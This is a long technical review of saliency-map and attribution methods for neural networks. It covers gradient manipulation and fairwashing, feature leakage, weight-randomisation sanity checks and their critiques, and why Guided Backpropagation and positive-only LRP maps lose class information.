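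Suppose a network has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two logits, 2·x1 and 0. Adding 5·x2 to both logits gives 2·x1 + 5·x2 and 5·x2. At the input (1, 1), the logits change from 2 and 0 to 7 and 5, but the probability of the first class stays at 88%. The first logit now has a slope of 2 for x1 and 5 for x2. A saliency map of this logit would highlight x2 as the more important input, even though changing x2 never affects the decision.

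The remedy is to differentiate something that the added function cannot affect, such as the probability or the difference between the two logits. The difference is 2·x1 in both versions, with slopes of 2 and 0. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) shows that adding the same term to every logit leaves the slopes of the probabilities unchanged. With two classes the choice hardly matters, because the slopes of the probability p are the slopes of the difference multiplied by p(1 − p), so both rank the features identically. With a thousand classes, using a difference requires the user to pick a second class to compare against, such as the runner-up, while the probability depends on all of them. However, the probability flattens as it approaches 0 or 1, so its slopes are very small for confident predictions.

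The remedy works when two networks have exactly the same probabilities, but Srinivas and Fleuret point out that nearly equal probabilities are not enough. Adding 0.001 × sin(10,000·x) to a network's loss changes the loss by at most 0.001 but the slope by up to 10.

The remedy also doesn't help if two networks agree only on realistic inputs. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved under a mild assumption about the data that any classifier has a counterpart with the same outputs on the data but almost arbitrary gradients. They propose keeping only the part of a gradient that lies along directions in which the data vary, because networks that agree on the data must have the same slopes in those directions.

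In their image experiments, the corrected maps of an unmanipulated network and a manipulated one looked much alike. They were also less noisy than ordinary gradient maps and much harder to manipulate. Finding the right directions is difficult, though. For simple images, Anders and colleagues estimated them from similar training images. For the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, they had to train a separate network, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and they expected larger photographs to be a challenge. The correction also discards information that an auditor might want about how a network responds to inputs unlike its training data.

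### Why the maps usually look sensible

If a logit's gradient can be almost anything, it is odd that gradient maps of ordinary networks tend to pick out recognisable objects. Srinivas and Fleuret's explanation is that a logit can also measure how typical an image is of the logit's class. Raising e to the power of a logit gives a positive number for every image, and one can read these numbers as the images' relative probabilities. The gradient of the "dog" logit then points towards images more typical of dogs. They hypothesise that gradient maps look sensible when these implicit probabilities are close to the real distribution of images.

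To test this, Srinivas and Fleuret trained four versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The first had ordinary training. The second had an extra term, called score-matching, that pulls the implicit probabilities towards the real distribution. The third had an "anti-score-matching" term that pushes them away from it, and the fourth had a penalty on large gradients. As a check, they generated images by adjusting random inputs to raise a class's logit, then had a separately trained classifier guess the class.

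| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Score-matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |

They then set the pixels with the smallest slopes to the image's average value and measured how well each network still classified the images. If the slopes are a good guide to importance, accuracy should fall slowly. It fell most slowly for the networks trained with score-matching or the gradient penalty and fastest for the one trained with anti-score-matching, as the hypothesis predicts.

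Those two networks might cope better with damaged images, so Srinivas and Fleuret ran a second test in which they used all four sets of slopes to identify unimportant pixels for the ordinary network. The slopes from the score-matching and gradient-penalty networks did this better than the ordinary network's own slopes. This is strange if a gradient map describes the particular network it comes from, but it fits the idea that the map mostly describes what the images are like. The experiment does not establish the cause. The gradient penalty, which does not target the distribution of images, worked at least as well on the generated images as score-matching did, so smoother gradients may be what helps. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to interpret any network not trained with one of these two methods.

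### Do the steepest pixels decide the class?

People who read a saliency map usually assume that pixels with larger slopes matter more to the prediction. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this assumption. They trained a network, ranked each image's pixels by the size of their slopes, and made two datasets. One kept only the top-ranked pixels of each image, for instance the top 10%, and the other kept only the same share from the bottom. They then trained a new network on each dataset. If the assumption is right, the network trained on the top-ranked pixels should classify better.

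The assumption held for simple networks trained on photographs of house numbers. On pictures of clothing, the ranking was mostly no better than a random one. For larger networks trained on two sets of ordinary photographs, CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the bottom-ranked pixels were more useful than the top-ranked ones, contrary to the assumption, as long as the datasets kept less than 40% of the pixels. Using the slopes of the loss, which are unaffected by a term common to all the logits, instead of the slopes of the logit did not change the findings.

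A weakness of this test is that the new networks may learn to use pixels that the original ignored. Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which they knew which pixels determined the class. Each image had two blocks, one above the other. One held the handwritten 0 or 1 that the network had to classify, and the other held a meaningless square pattern. The digit was at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest. The trained networks classified 99.99% of the images correctly, and blanking out the square pattern changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the gradient maps highlighted both blocks.

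When Shah and colleagues put the digit at the top of every image, the maps highlighted only the digit. They concluded that a gradient map also highlights places where useful features appear in other images, which they call feature leakage. They proved that this can happen in a simplified setting where each input consists of several blocks. One block in the first half contains a signal that reveals the class, and the second half contains only noise. Training a very wide network with one hidden layer can produce a classifier whose slopes are equally large for every block in the first half and zero for the second half. The map then separates the blocks where a signal could appear from those where it never does, but it doesn't show which block contains the signal in a particular input.

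The gradient is correct as a slope, because the network would respond if a signal appeared in one of the empty blocks. In the same way, the slope of −6 correctly describes how the refuse logit would respond to a higher income. Randomisation tests confirm that the plain gradient depends on what a network has learned. But the gradient identifies places that could affect a decision, and it is a mistake to assume that they all did.

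In the simplest version of Shah and colleagues' data, the empty blocks contain zeros, so multiplying the slopes by the input would remove the leak. That would not work for the images with the square pattern, whose pixels are not zero. Adversarial training did work. It repeatedly alters the training images slightly to cause errors, and the network learns to withstand these changes. The gradient maps of networks trained this way highlighted the digit and suppressed the pattern, and their top-ranked pixels were more useful than their bottom-ranked ones on all four sets of real images. But adversarial training produces a different network, so it cannot explain a decision that an ordinary network has already made.

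## Do saliency maps change when the network's weights are scrambled?

A saliency map can explain a network's decision only if it depends on that network. A simple test is to replace the learned weights with random numbers, redraw the map and compare it with the original. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same cannot be describing anything the original network learned.

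In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Julius Adebayo and colleagues scrambled networks' weights and found that some widely used methods produced nearly the same maps as before. One network estimated children's ages in months from X-rays of their bones. The researchers drew a map with a method called Guided Backpropagation, then replaced every weight with a random number and drew the map again. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable, although the network with random weights could not estimate age.

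The main methods they tested were the plain gradient, gradient-times-input (each pixel's slope multiplied by its value), Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and three variants of these:

- SmoothGrad adds random noise to several copies of the image and averages their maps.
- Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but replaces negative numbers with zero whenever the backward pass goes through a ReLU.
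- Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM heatmap by the Guided Backpropagation map, pixel by pixel.

### Scrambling the weights and shuffling the labels

For the weight test, Adebayo's team used Inception v3, a network that classifies the photographs in the ImageNet collection. They replaced the weights of the top layer, which produces the logits, with random values, then did the same to each block below it in turn, redrawing the maps each time. After 17 stages no learned weights were left. In a second version they scrambled one layer at a time and left the others intact, to find out which layers each map depended on. They ran the same tests on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

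In the loan network, the weights from units A and B to "refuse" are 2 and −1, and the slopes are 3 for debt and −6 for income. If we scramble the top layer by replacing the two weights with −0.3 and 0.8, the slopes become −1.1 and 3.5. Both change sign, so the gradient depends on the weights. But ranking the inputs only by the size of their slopes still puts income ahead of debt.

The label test scrambles the training data instead. Adebayo's team shuffled the labels of the digit and clothing pictures, so that a picture of a 7 might be labelled 2, and trained new networks on them. These networks were large enough to memorise the shuffled labels, so they reached more than 95% accuracy on their training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. The team then compared these networks' saliency maps with those of normally trained networks. They argue that if an explanation of diagnoses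 from CT scans stays the same when the diagnoses are assigned at random, it does not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" measures the similarity of two maps in several ways. Spearman rank correlation, computed both with and without the signs of the scores, is 1 if both maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps patch by patch, and another measure compares the directions of their edges. As a calibration, the paper compares real gradient maps with random noise, and every measure gives a value within 0.005 of zero.

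### Which maps changed

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests, since their maps changed when the weights were random and when the labels were random. SmoothGrad's maps also changed substantially, although Mucsányi and colleagues point out that the resulting maps look like a noisy drawing of the image's edges rather than pure noise.

Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. In the weight test, Adebayo's team saw no change in the maps from either method on any network or dataset, however many layers they scrambled. Scrambling any single layer also made almost no difference. With shuffled labels, the Guided Backpropagation maps did change, but they still marked most of the digit as evidence for the class.

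Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input gave mixed results. In a photograph of a junco, a small bird, its outline was still visible in both maps after the researchers had scrambled many of the network's blocks. The maps also still scored as similar on SSIM and on the measures that ignore signs. But the rank correlation with signs included fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. A pixel that had counted in favour of "junco" was now about as likely to count against it. In the label test, too, the signs changed but the shape of the digit remained. Someone judging these maps by eye could easily mistake one from a network trained on random labels for a real explanation.

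### Why the image stays visible

Multiplying by the input explains the mixed results. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the background pixels are 0, so their score is 0 whatever their slope is. Only the strokes can get a score, so the map has the shape of the digit even if the slopes are random. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (Gupta and Arora, 2019) describes the general case, in which scrambling turns the gradient into something like a random list of numbers, and an image multiplied by one random list looks much like the same image multiplied by another. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline has the same property because it multiplies by each pixel's difference from black, which is the pixel's value.

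Guided Backpropagation does not multiply by the input, so something else must keep its maps stable. Adebayo's team compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing program that marks sharp changes in brightness. The detector uses no network and no training, yet its output looked strikingly like some of the maps. Guided Backpropagation and its variants matched it most closely by SSIM. When the researchers blanked out everything in an image except its edges, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM still produced similar maps.

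A saliency map that highlights edges looks convincing because those edges include the outlines of objects. A viewer who expects the network to use the bird in an image sees the bird's outline in the map and takes it as confirmation.

Edges can appear in a saliency map without any learning, as a very small network shows. The network slides one filter, a 3 × 3 grid of weights, across the image, applies ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Each pixel affects up to nine positions, and its slope is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to the positions where the ReLU is on. In an evenly coloured area, all nine positions are on or all nine are off, so every pixel there has the same slope. Near an edge, some are on and some are off, so the slopes differ and the edge shows up in the map. This happens with random filter weights and with the plain gradient. Adebayo's team suggested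 that something similar might happen in deeper networks, but did not prove it.

### The objection about signs

The dispute about these tests began before the main study came out. A workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), reported that networks with random weights produce explanations "both visually and quantitatively similar" to those of trained ones. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, argued in reply that the numerical similarity came from ignoring signs and from counting pixels that could not have changed.

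Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image of a handwritten digit are black. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives each of them a score of exactly 0 in any network. When pixels are ranked by the absolute value of their scores, the black ones tie for last place in the maps from both the trained and the scrambled network, and the digit's pixels rank above them. The rank correlation between the maps is then high even if the scores within the digit are unrelated. If the same 80% of entries in two lists are zero and the rest are random positive numbers, the rank correlation is about 0.98.

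Sundararajan and Taly recomputed the correlations for 50 digits and got three different answers for the same scrambled networks:

| How they compared the maps | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Signs ignored, all pixels | nearly 1.0 |
| Signs ignored, only pixels that are not black | about 0.4 |
| Signs kept, all pixels | 0.0 |

The correlation of 0.4 also comes from the image. When Sundararajan and Taly multiplied the non-black pixels by two unrelated sets of random numbers, the results had a correlation of 0.42, because bright pixels tend to get large scores in both. They also pointed out that the sum of the scores shrank towards zero as they scrambled the network. Readers can't see this change on a map that always stretches its colours over the full range.

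*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* answers the objection by reporting the correlations both with and without signs. It confirms that the signed correlation is about zero, so the two sides agree on the numbers. Sundararajan and Taly did not claim to have shown that Integrated Gradients is trustworthy, and they accepted that people look at the pictures rather than the scores. The warning about visual similarity still applies to users of ordinary heatmaps, though less to someone who uses the signed scores.

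### Does the result depend on the task?

In a picture with a single centred digit, even a random network responds mainly to the digit, because there is nothing else to respond to. An accurate map would therefore highlight the digit for both the trained and the random network. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that similar maps may be evidence about the task rather than the method. They describe the task as a confounder, a common cause that can distort the apparent effect of one thing on another, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers use for the test. They recommend running the test on several tasks.

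They designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on a part of the image that a random network would not single out. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify what was added, if anything, and another to identify the digit. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. The trained networks' maps highlighted the object that determined the label, and the random networks' maps looked different. This held for both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation, so both methods passed the test.

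Yona and Greenfeld present example maps without measuring their similarity. The examples are enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation never depends on the weights, but they do not remove the objection to using the method on ordinary photographs. The original weight test compared maps of the same image, so it correctly showed that scrambling had little effect on the maps for those images. The causal argument is a reason not to generalise from those images to all tasks.

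Language tasks give different results again. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) compared Inception v3's image maps with explanations of BERT, a language model they had trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. For images, they computed Integrated Gradients with and without the final multiplication by the input. Without the multiplication, the maps looked random from the third stage of scrambling onwards, and their SSIM with the originals was about half as high. For text, both versions changed. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the researchers added up the scores for these numbers to get one score per word. Positive and negative scores could then cancel out, and no outline remained visible.

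Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing maps with and without multiplication by the input. They also say the original study concluded that gradient-based methods in general are inadequate. That overstates the study's conclusion, since the plain gradient passed its test.

### What scrambling leaves intact

In the loan network, income still ranked above debt after we scrambled the top layer because unit B, which we did not change, still multiplied income by 4. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) make this point about large networks in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. If the lower layers do not respond to some part of an image, no set of weights above them can make the output respond to it. A faithful map should therefore leave that part blank both before and after the scrambling.

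Strong activations also tend to keep their influence when weights are scrambled. Suppose two groups of equal size feed into a unit through random weights, and every activation in the first group is at least ten times as large as any in the second. Binder and colleagues proved that if the first group's total contribution is positive, the second has at most about a 3% chance of matching it. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When the researchers scrambled one layer of such a network, its logits for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original ones. If scrambling has little effect on a network, a faithful saliency map should stay nearly the same.

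Their other objection is that the test rewards noise. SSIM includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much the scores vary within a patch of each map, σ_AB measures how far they vary together, and C is a small constant. If a map is pure noise, σ_AB is about zero and so is the whole factor. A method that produced random dots would therefore get an excellent result. The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives the plain gradient an advantage that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

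Binder and colleagues also compared the methods by blurring the regions that each map ranked highest and recording how far the network's confidence fell. Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input, although it had ranked below them in the weight test. They acknowledge that blurring is also flawed because it produces unnatural images. They advise using the weight test only to establish whether scrambling changes a map, not to rank the methods that pass.

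The argument about intact lower layers applies only when some of the learned weights remain, but Guided Backpropagation's maps stayed the same even when Adebayo's team had scrambled all the weights in Inception v3 and in the bone-age network.

### Two repaired tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to correct these faults. One of their tests scrambles the layers from the bottom up and averages each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image, which removes much of the noise. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad then did worse, as Binder and colleagues would predict, while Guided Backpropagation's score hardly changed. However, the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods only shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so the noise that averaging removes accounts for only about a tenth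 of the gap.

The other test scrambles the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes:

(complexity after − complexity before) / complexity before

Complexity here is the entropy of the scores, which is high when they are spread evenly over many values. On this test, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient. But rearranging all the pixels of a map would not change its entropy, so the test does not directly measure whether the map has changed. Some rankings were also odd, with Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad sometimes below randomly generated maps.

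Hedström and colleagues scored the reliability of all three tests on a scale where 1 is perfect. The repaired versions usually did better than the original, but every score was between 0.52 and 0.74. They also found that every method's maps changed to some degree when the network was random, so all the methods passed a simple yes-or-no test. They advise against relying on any single measure.

### What remains of the original conclusions

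All of these critics accept that an explanation should depend on the network it explains. The warning against judging maps by eye also holds, since the Integrated Gradients maps from the original and scrambled networks looked alike even though their signs were unrelated.

On standard photographs and digits, Guided Backpropagation's maps change very little even when no learned weights remain, so a user cannot tell from such a map whether the network was trained. It is too strong to call the method independent of the network, because its maps do change on other tasks and under other measures. The evidence also doesn't support ranking methods by how much their maps change, or preferring the plain gradient for every purpose because its maps change more than Guided Backpropagation's.

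### Why passing is not enough

A map can depend on the weights and still be useless. A program could add up all of a network's weights, use the total to seed a random number generator, and colour the pixels with the output. Almost any change to the weights would produce a completely different map, so the program would pass the weight test even though its maps would explain nothing.

Real methods can also pass this test for reasons that have little to do with faithfulness. Gupta and Arora added a competition between classes to gradient-times-input. They compute a map for every class and keep a pixel only if the chosen class gives it a more extreme score than every other class does. In a random network, each class is equally likely to give a pixel the most extreme score, so with 1,000 classes more than 99% of the pixels are removed. The map goes almost blank, and the method passes. The competition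 may well remove irrelevant pixels from the maps of trained networks, but the blank map is not evidence of that, because it follows from the number of classes.

The plain gradient also passes the weight test, although it gives both smoke detectors a slope of zero and highlighted the meaningless squares in Shah and colleagues' images. Mucsányi and colleagues therefore call the test a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet. Failing it is a good reason to distrust a map, at least for that network and task, but a map that passes can still be wrong in other ways.

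### Transformers and language models

The weight test is now a routine part of evaluating explanations. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, lists it among the standard measures of fidelity and also lists its critics. The test still catches problems in new methods. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) proposes several ways to explain an image network. After the researchers scrambled the last three layers, the maps from one method, SplitLRP, kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals, while the maps from two others changed strongly.

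Researchers have also changed how they measure similarity. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. The choice of measure matters a great deal in *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which applies the test to a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and repeatedly exchanges information between them. The table gives the similarity between maps made before and after complete scrambling. Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of scores point in the same direction. The last column gives the overlap between the highest-scoring tenths of the two maps, which would be about 10% by chance.

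| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.63 | 0.09 | 23% |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to transformers | 0.92 | 0.03 | 19% |
| RISE, which covers random parts of the image | 0.999 | −0.08 | 10% |

RISE's maps before and after scrambling the weights are unrelated by two of the three measures. Only cosine similarity makes RISE seem completely independent of the weights, because its maps are smooth, with similar scores everywhere, and any two such maps have a cosine similarity close to 1.

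The same check is useful for other kinds of explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper gives a similar example from a BERT model with random weights. Some patterns in the model's activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations did better than chance. The paper recommends comparing every finding about a trained network with the same analysis of a scrambled one, although it calls this a low bar.

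In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained and randomized language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They used sparse autoencoders, small additional networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few "features" from a large stock. Another language model then describes what each feature responds to, and the description is scored on how well it picks out the text that activates the feature. Many researchers take high scores as a sign that they have found meaningful parts of the model.

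In many settings the scores were similar for trained and random models, particularly the larger ones. They dropped to near chance only when Heap and colleagues gave the model fresh random numbers each time a word appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation. A random network evidently preserves enough information about each word for a feature to track it. In the trained models, however, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, while in the random models they stayed tied to one word or a handful.

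## Why do some maps ignore the layers that make the decision?

The first layers of an image network detect simple patterns such as edges, and the last layers combine them into a logit for each class. If scrambling the last layers hardly changes a map, the map can't explain why the network classified an image as "cat" rather than "dog". Guided Backpropagation and several other methods that alter the rules of backpropagation have this problem on ordinary photographs. Most of them discard or give less weight to negative numbers on the way back from the logit, which removes much of the information about the class.

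### How Guided Backpropagation redraws the image

Suppose a ReLU received the sum y on the forward pass, and the slope R reaches it on the backward pass. The two methods treat R differently:

- **Ordinary gradient:** pass on R if y is positive, and 0 otherwise.
- **Guided Backpropagation:** pass on R if both y and R are positive, and 0 otherwise.

An older method, DeconvNet, checks only whether R is positive.

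In the loan network, the refuse logit has a slope of 2 with respect to unit A and −1 with respect to unit B. Both units are on, so the ordinary gradient includes both slopes and gives 3 for debt and −6 for income. Guided Backpropagation discards the negative slope and gives 2 for debt and −2 for income. This leaves out the effect of unit B, which lowers the refuse logit.

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) showed why this rule tends to reproduce the image. They analysed a network with random weights, in which one layer applies filters to small patches of the image and feeds a second layer that produces the logits.

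Suppose a patch has two pixels with values 2 and 0, and there are four filters with weights (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only the first two filters give a positive weighted sum of the pixels and switch on, and adding their weights gives (2, 0), which equals the patch. If these two filters connect to the "cat" logit with weights 1 and −1, the ordinary gradient is (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2), which does not resemble the patch. Guided Backpropagation drops the negative term and gives (1, 1), which is closer to the patch.

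When there are many random filters, the active ones average out to the patch. The positive class weights are unrelated to the filters, so they don't change this average, whichever class they belong to. Nie and colleagues proved that with enough filters, Guided Backpropagation approximately recovers the image for every class, while the ordinary gradient is random noise. Smaller patches need fewer filters. In their experiments, a network with small patches and 64 filters reconstructed the image better than a network with 70,000 hidden units that each received the whole image.

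The proof assumes random filters, so it does not cover trained networks. Nie and colleagues argue that trained filters mostly ignore patches without edges, so the map becomes a partial reconstruction. They tested this on VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers followed by three dense layers. Convolutional layers slide filters across the image, while dense layers connect every unit to every unit in the layer before. For each of 10,000 photographs, they compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes. The two maps differed much more with the ordinary gradient than with Guided Backpropagation or DeconvNet. In another test, they altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed substantially, but the other two hardly did.

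Randomising VGG-16's dense layers also had little effect on Guided Backpropagation's map, but randomising the first convolutional layer blurred it, so the early layers do affect the map. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) later confirmed in *When Explanations Lie* that a bug in the code of Adebayo's team had kept the method's maps identical when the early layers were randomised. The bug weakens the original finding that the maps stay the same even when no learned weights remain, but not the finding about the last layers, which Sixt and colleagues reproduced.

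### Sharing out the logit

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, treats the logit as an amount to share out among the inputs. Working backwards, each unit divides its share, called its relevance, among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. In the basic rule, unit i receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

where xᵢ is its activation, wᵢⱼ is its weight to unit j in the next layer, and Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j. The total stays the same from layer to layer. A common variant, the ε-rule, adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by a number close to zero.

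For the loan applicant, the refuse logit of 3 is the sum of 4 from unit A and −1 from unit B, so A receives a relevance of 4 and B receives −1. Unit A's activation of 2 is the sum of 3 from debt and −1 from income, so debt receives 3/2 of A's relevance, or 6, and income receives −1/2 of it, or −2. In the same way, unit B passes 3 to debt and −4 to income. The totals are 9 for debt and −6 for income, which equal the slopes times the inputs. Sixt and colleagues note that earlier work had shown that the basic rule always equals gradient-times-input in ordinary ReLU networks.

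The αβ-rule separates positive from negative contributions. It multiplies the positive shares by α and the negative shares by β, then subtracts the second from the first, with α − β = 1. Setting α to 1 and β to 0 ignores negative contributions altogether. This positive-only rule gives the loan applicant quite different scores:

| Rule | Refuse: debt | Refuse: income | Grant: debt | Grant: income |
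|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 9 | −6 | −1.5 | 3.5 |
| Positive-only | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The positive-only rule attributes half of the grant logit to debt, even though more debt would lower that logit. Unit A raises the logit slightly, and unit B raises it more. Debt increases A and decreases B, but the rule counts only the increase in A.

Researchers had practical reasons to use the rule anyway. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that it was more stable than α = 2, β = 1 on a deep image network, and *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) describes it as a default choice in computer vision. The basic rule is sensitive to tiny changes. In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) applied a perturbation with a standard deviation of 0.00001, which changed the basic rule's map of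 VGG-16 by 1.5% and the maps from the other rules they tested by 0.06% to 0.11%.

### Why the starting class drops out

Suppose each layer of a network has two units, and the positive-only rule shares out relevance according to this matrix:

A = [[0.7, 0.4], [0.3, 0.6]]

The first column means that the first unit passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second. The second unit passes on 40% and 60%. If "cat" starts with all its relevance on the first unit and "dog" with all of it on the second, the shares become more alike with every layer:

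| Layers passed | Shares for "cat" | Shares for "dog" | Difference in each entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700, 0.300 | 0.400, 0.600 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.610, 0.390 | 0.520, 0.480 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 | 0.027 |
| 4 | 0.575, 0.425 | 0.567, 0.433 | 0.008 |

Each layer mixes the shares and makes them more alike for the two classes. After many layers, the first unit gets about 57% and the second 43%, whichever class is being explained. The product of the matrices then has rank one, so all its columns are multiples of a single column.

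Sixt and colleagues proved a general version for a sequence of matrices A₁, A₂, A₃, … with no negative entries and no columns of zeros. The matrices' sizes must stay bounded and their entries must approach a limit. If the limiting matrix has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles, the product A₁A₂A₃… approaches a rank-one matrix cγᵀ. Multiplying this matrix by any starting relevance v gives c × (γᵀv). Because γᵀv is a single number, the starting class can change the scale or sign of the map but not its pattern. Software usually rescales a map before displaying it, which hides the difference in scale too.

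We can picture the proof by drawing the columns of the first matrix as arrows from one point. They have no negative entries, so they form a cone within the positive quadrant. Multiplying by the next matrix replaces each arrow with a mixture of the old ones, so the new arrows stay inside the cone. The conditions ensure that the cone keeps narrowing until only one direction remains.

Two columns without negative entries are orthogonal only if no row is nonzero in both, as when a layer copies each unit separately. Dense layers meet the theorem's conditions. In convolutional layers, units far apart in the image share no inputs, so relevance converges first within each location and only gradually across the whole image.

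Real networks have a limited number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters. In a simulation, Sixt and colleagues multiplied random positive matrices of roughly the sizes in VGG-16. The columns of the product became identical, up to rounding errors, after seven multiplications.

### Which methods failed

Sixt and colleagues used 200 images to test a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, as well as VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a 50-layer network with skip connections. In one test, they replaced the relevance at a late layer with two unrelated lists of random numbers, propagated each list back, and measured the cosine similarity between the two results. On the six-layer network, the median similarity for the positive-only rule was above 0.999999, so the two results were typically almost identical apart from their scale.

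They also compared maps for the correct class with maps for a random class. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the methods that converged and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest. For one picture on VGG-16, the positive-only rule gave almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

These methods failed:

- **LRP with the positive-only rule, Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backpropagation.** All three use the positive-only rule, so the theorem applies to them directly.
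- **LRP with α = 2 and β = 1.** Its matrices contain negative entries, but it converged in the experiments anyway. With α = 5 and β = 4 it converged less on VGG-16, but the maps were noisy.
- **PatternNet and PatternAttribution.** These replace or multiply the weights with patterns estimated from data. The evidence for PatternAttribution is mostly empirical and comes from a single set of patterns.
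- **Guided Backpropagation, DeconvNet and RectGrad.** RectGrad discards all but the largest contributions. The theorem does not cover these methods because they choose what to discard during the backward pass, but Nie and colleagues' analysis explains the first two.

The plain gradient doesn't have this problem because its matrices keep the signs of the weights. If the matrix in the example were [[0.7, −0.4], [0.4, 0.7]], its columns would stay at right angles however many times we multiplied it by itself. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad average plain gradients, so they don't have the problem either.

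DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues proposed, compares each activation with its value for a baseline input. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets them mix. For example, negative relevance becomes positive when it passes through a negative weight. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence that the mixing prevents convergence.

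Many users may have missed the problem because most photographs in the standard datasets show a single object, and a map of that object looks right whichever class it is meant to explain. The problem may also do little harm in some applications. For example, other researchers had used the positive-only rule to locate signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, and Sixt and colleagues think simple local features may be enough for that task.

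### Mixing the rules

LRP's developers often use different rules at different depths. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) uses the ε-rule near the output, a rule that favours positive contributions in the middle, and a special rule near the input. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) describes another mixture as a suggested best practice, with the basic rule in the dense layers and the αβ-rule in the convolutional ones.

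Sixt and colleagues found that this second mixture helped only partly. On VGG-16, scrambling the weights did change the maps, but mainly by making whole regions stronger or weaker. The dense layers could not change which details stood out within a region. On ResNet-50, the maps still converged. That network has only one dense layer, and its last convolutional layers work on a grid of just 7 × 7 positions, so relevance mixes across the whole image.

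Another fix is to subtract a map for the other classes from the map for the chosen class. In the two-unit example, subtracting the "dog" shares from the "cat" shares after four layers gives 0.008 and −0.008. The result depends on the class, but it is the small difference that remained after the mixing.

Binder and colleagues, several of whom helped develop LRP, replied that Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than gradient-based methods in their blurring test. This is evidence that LRP finds regions the network relies on, but not that its maps depend on the class. On a photograph with one main object, a map that highlights the object for every class could also do well.

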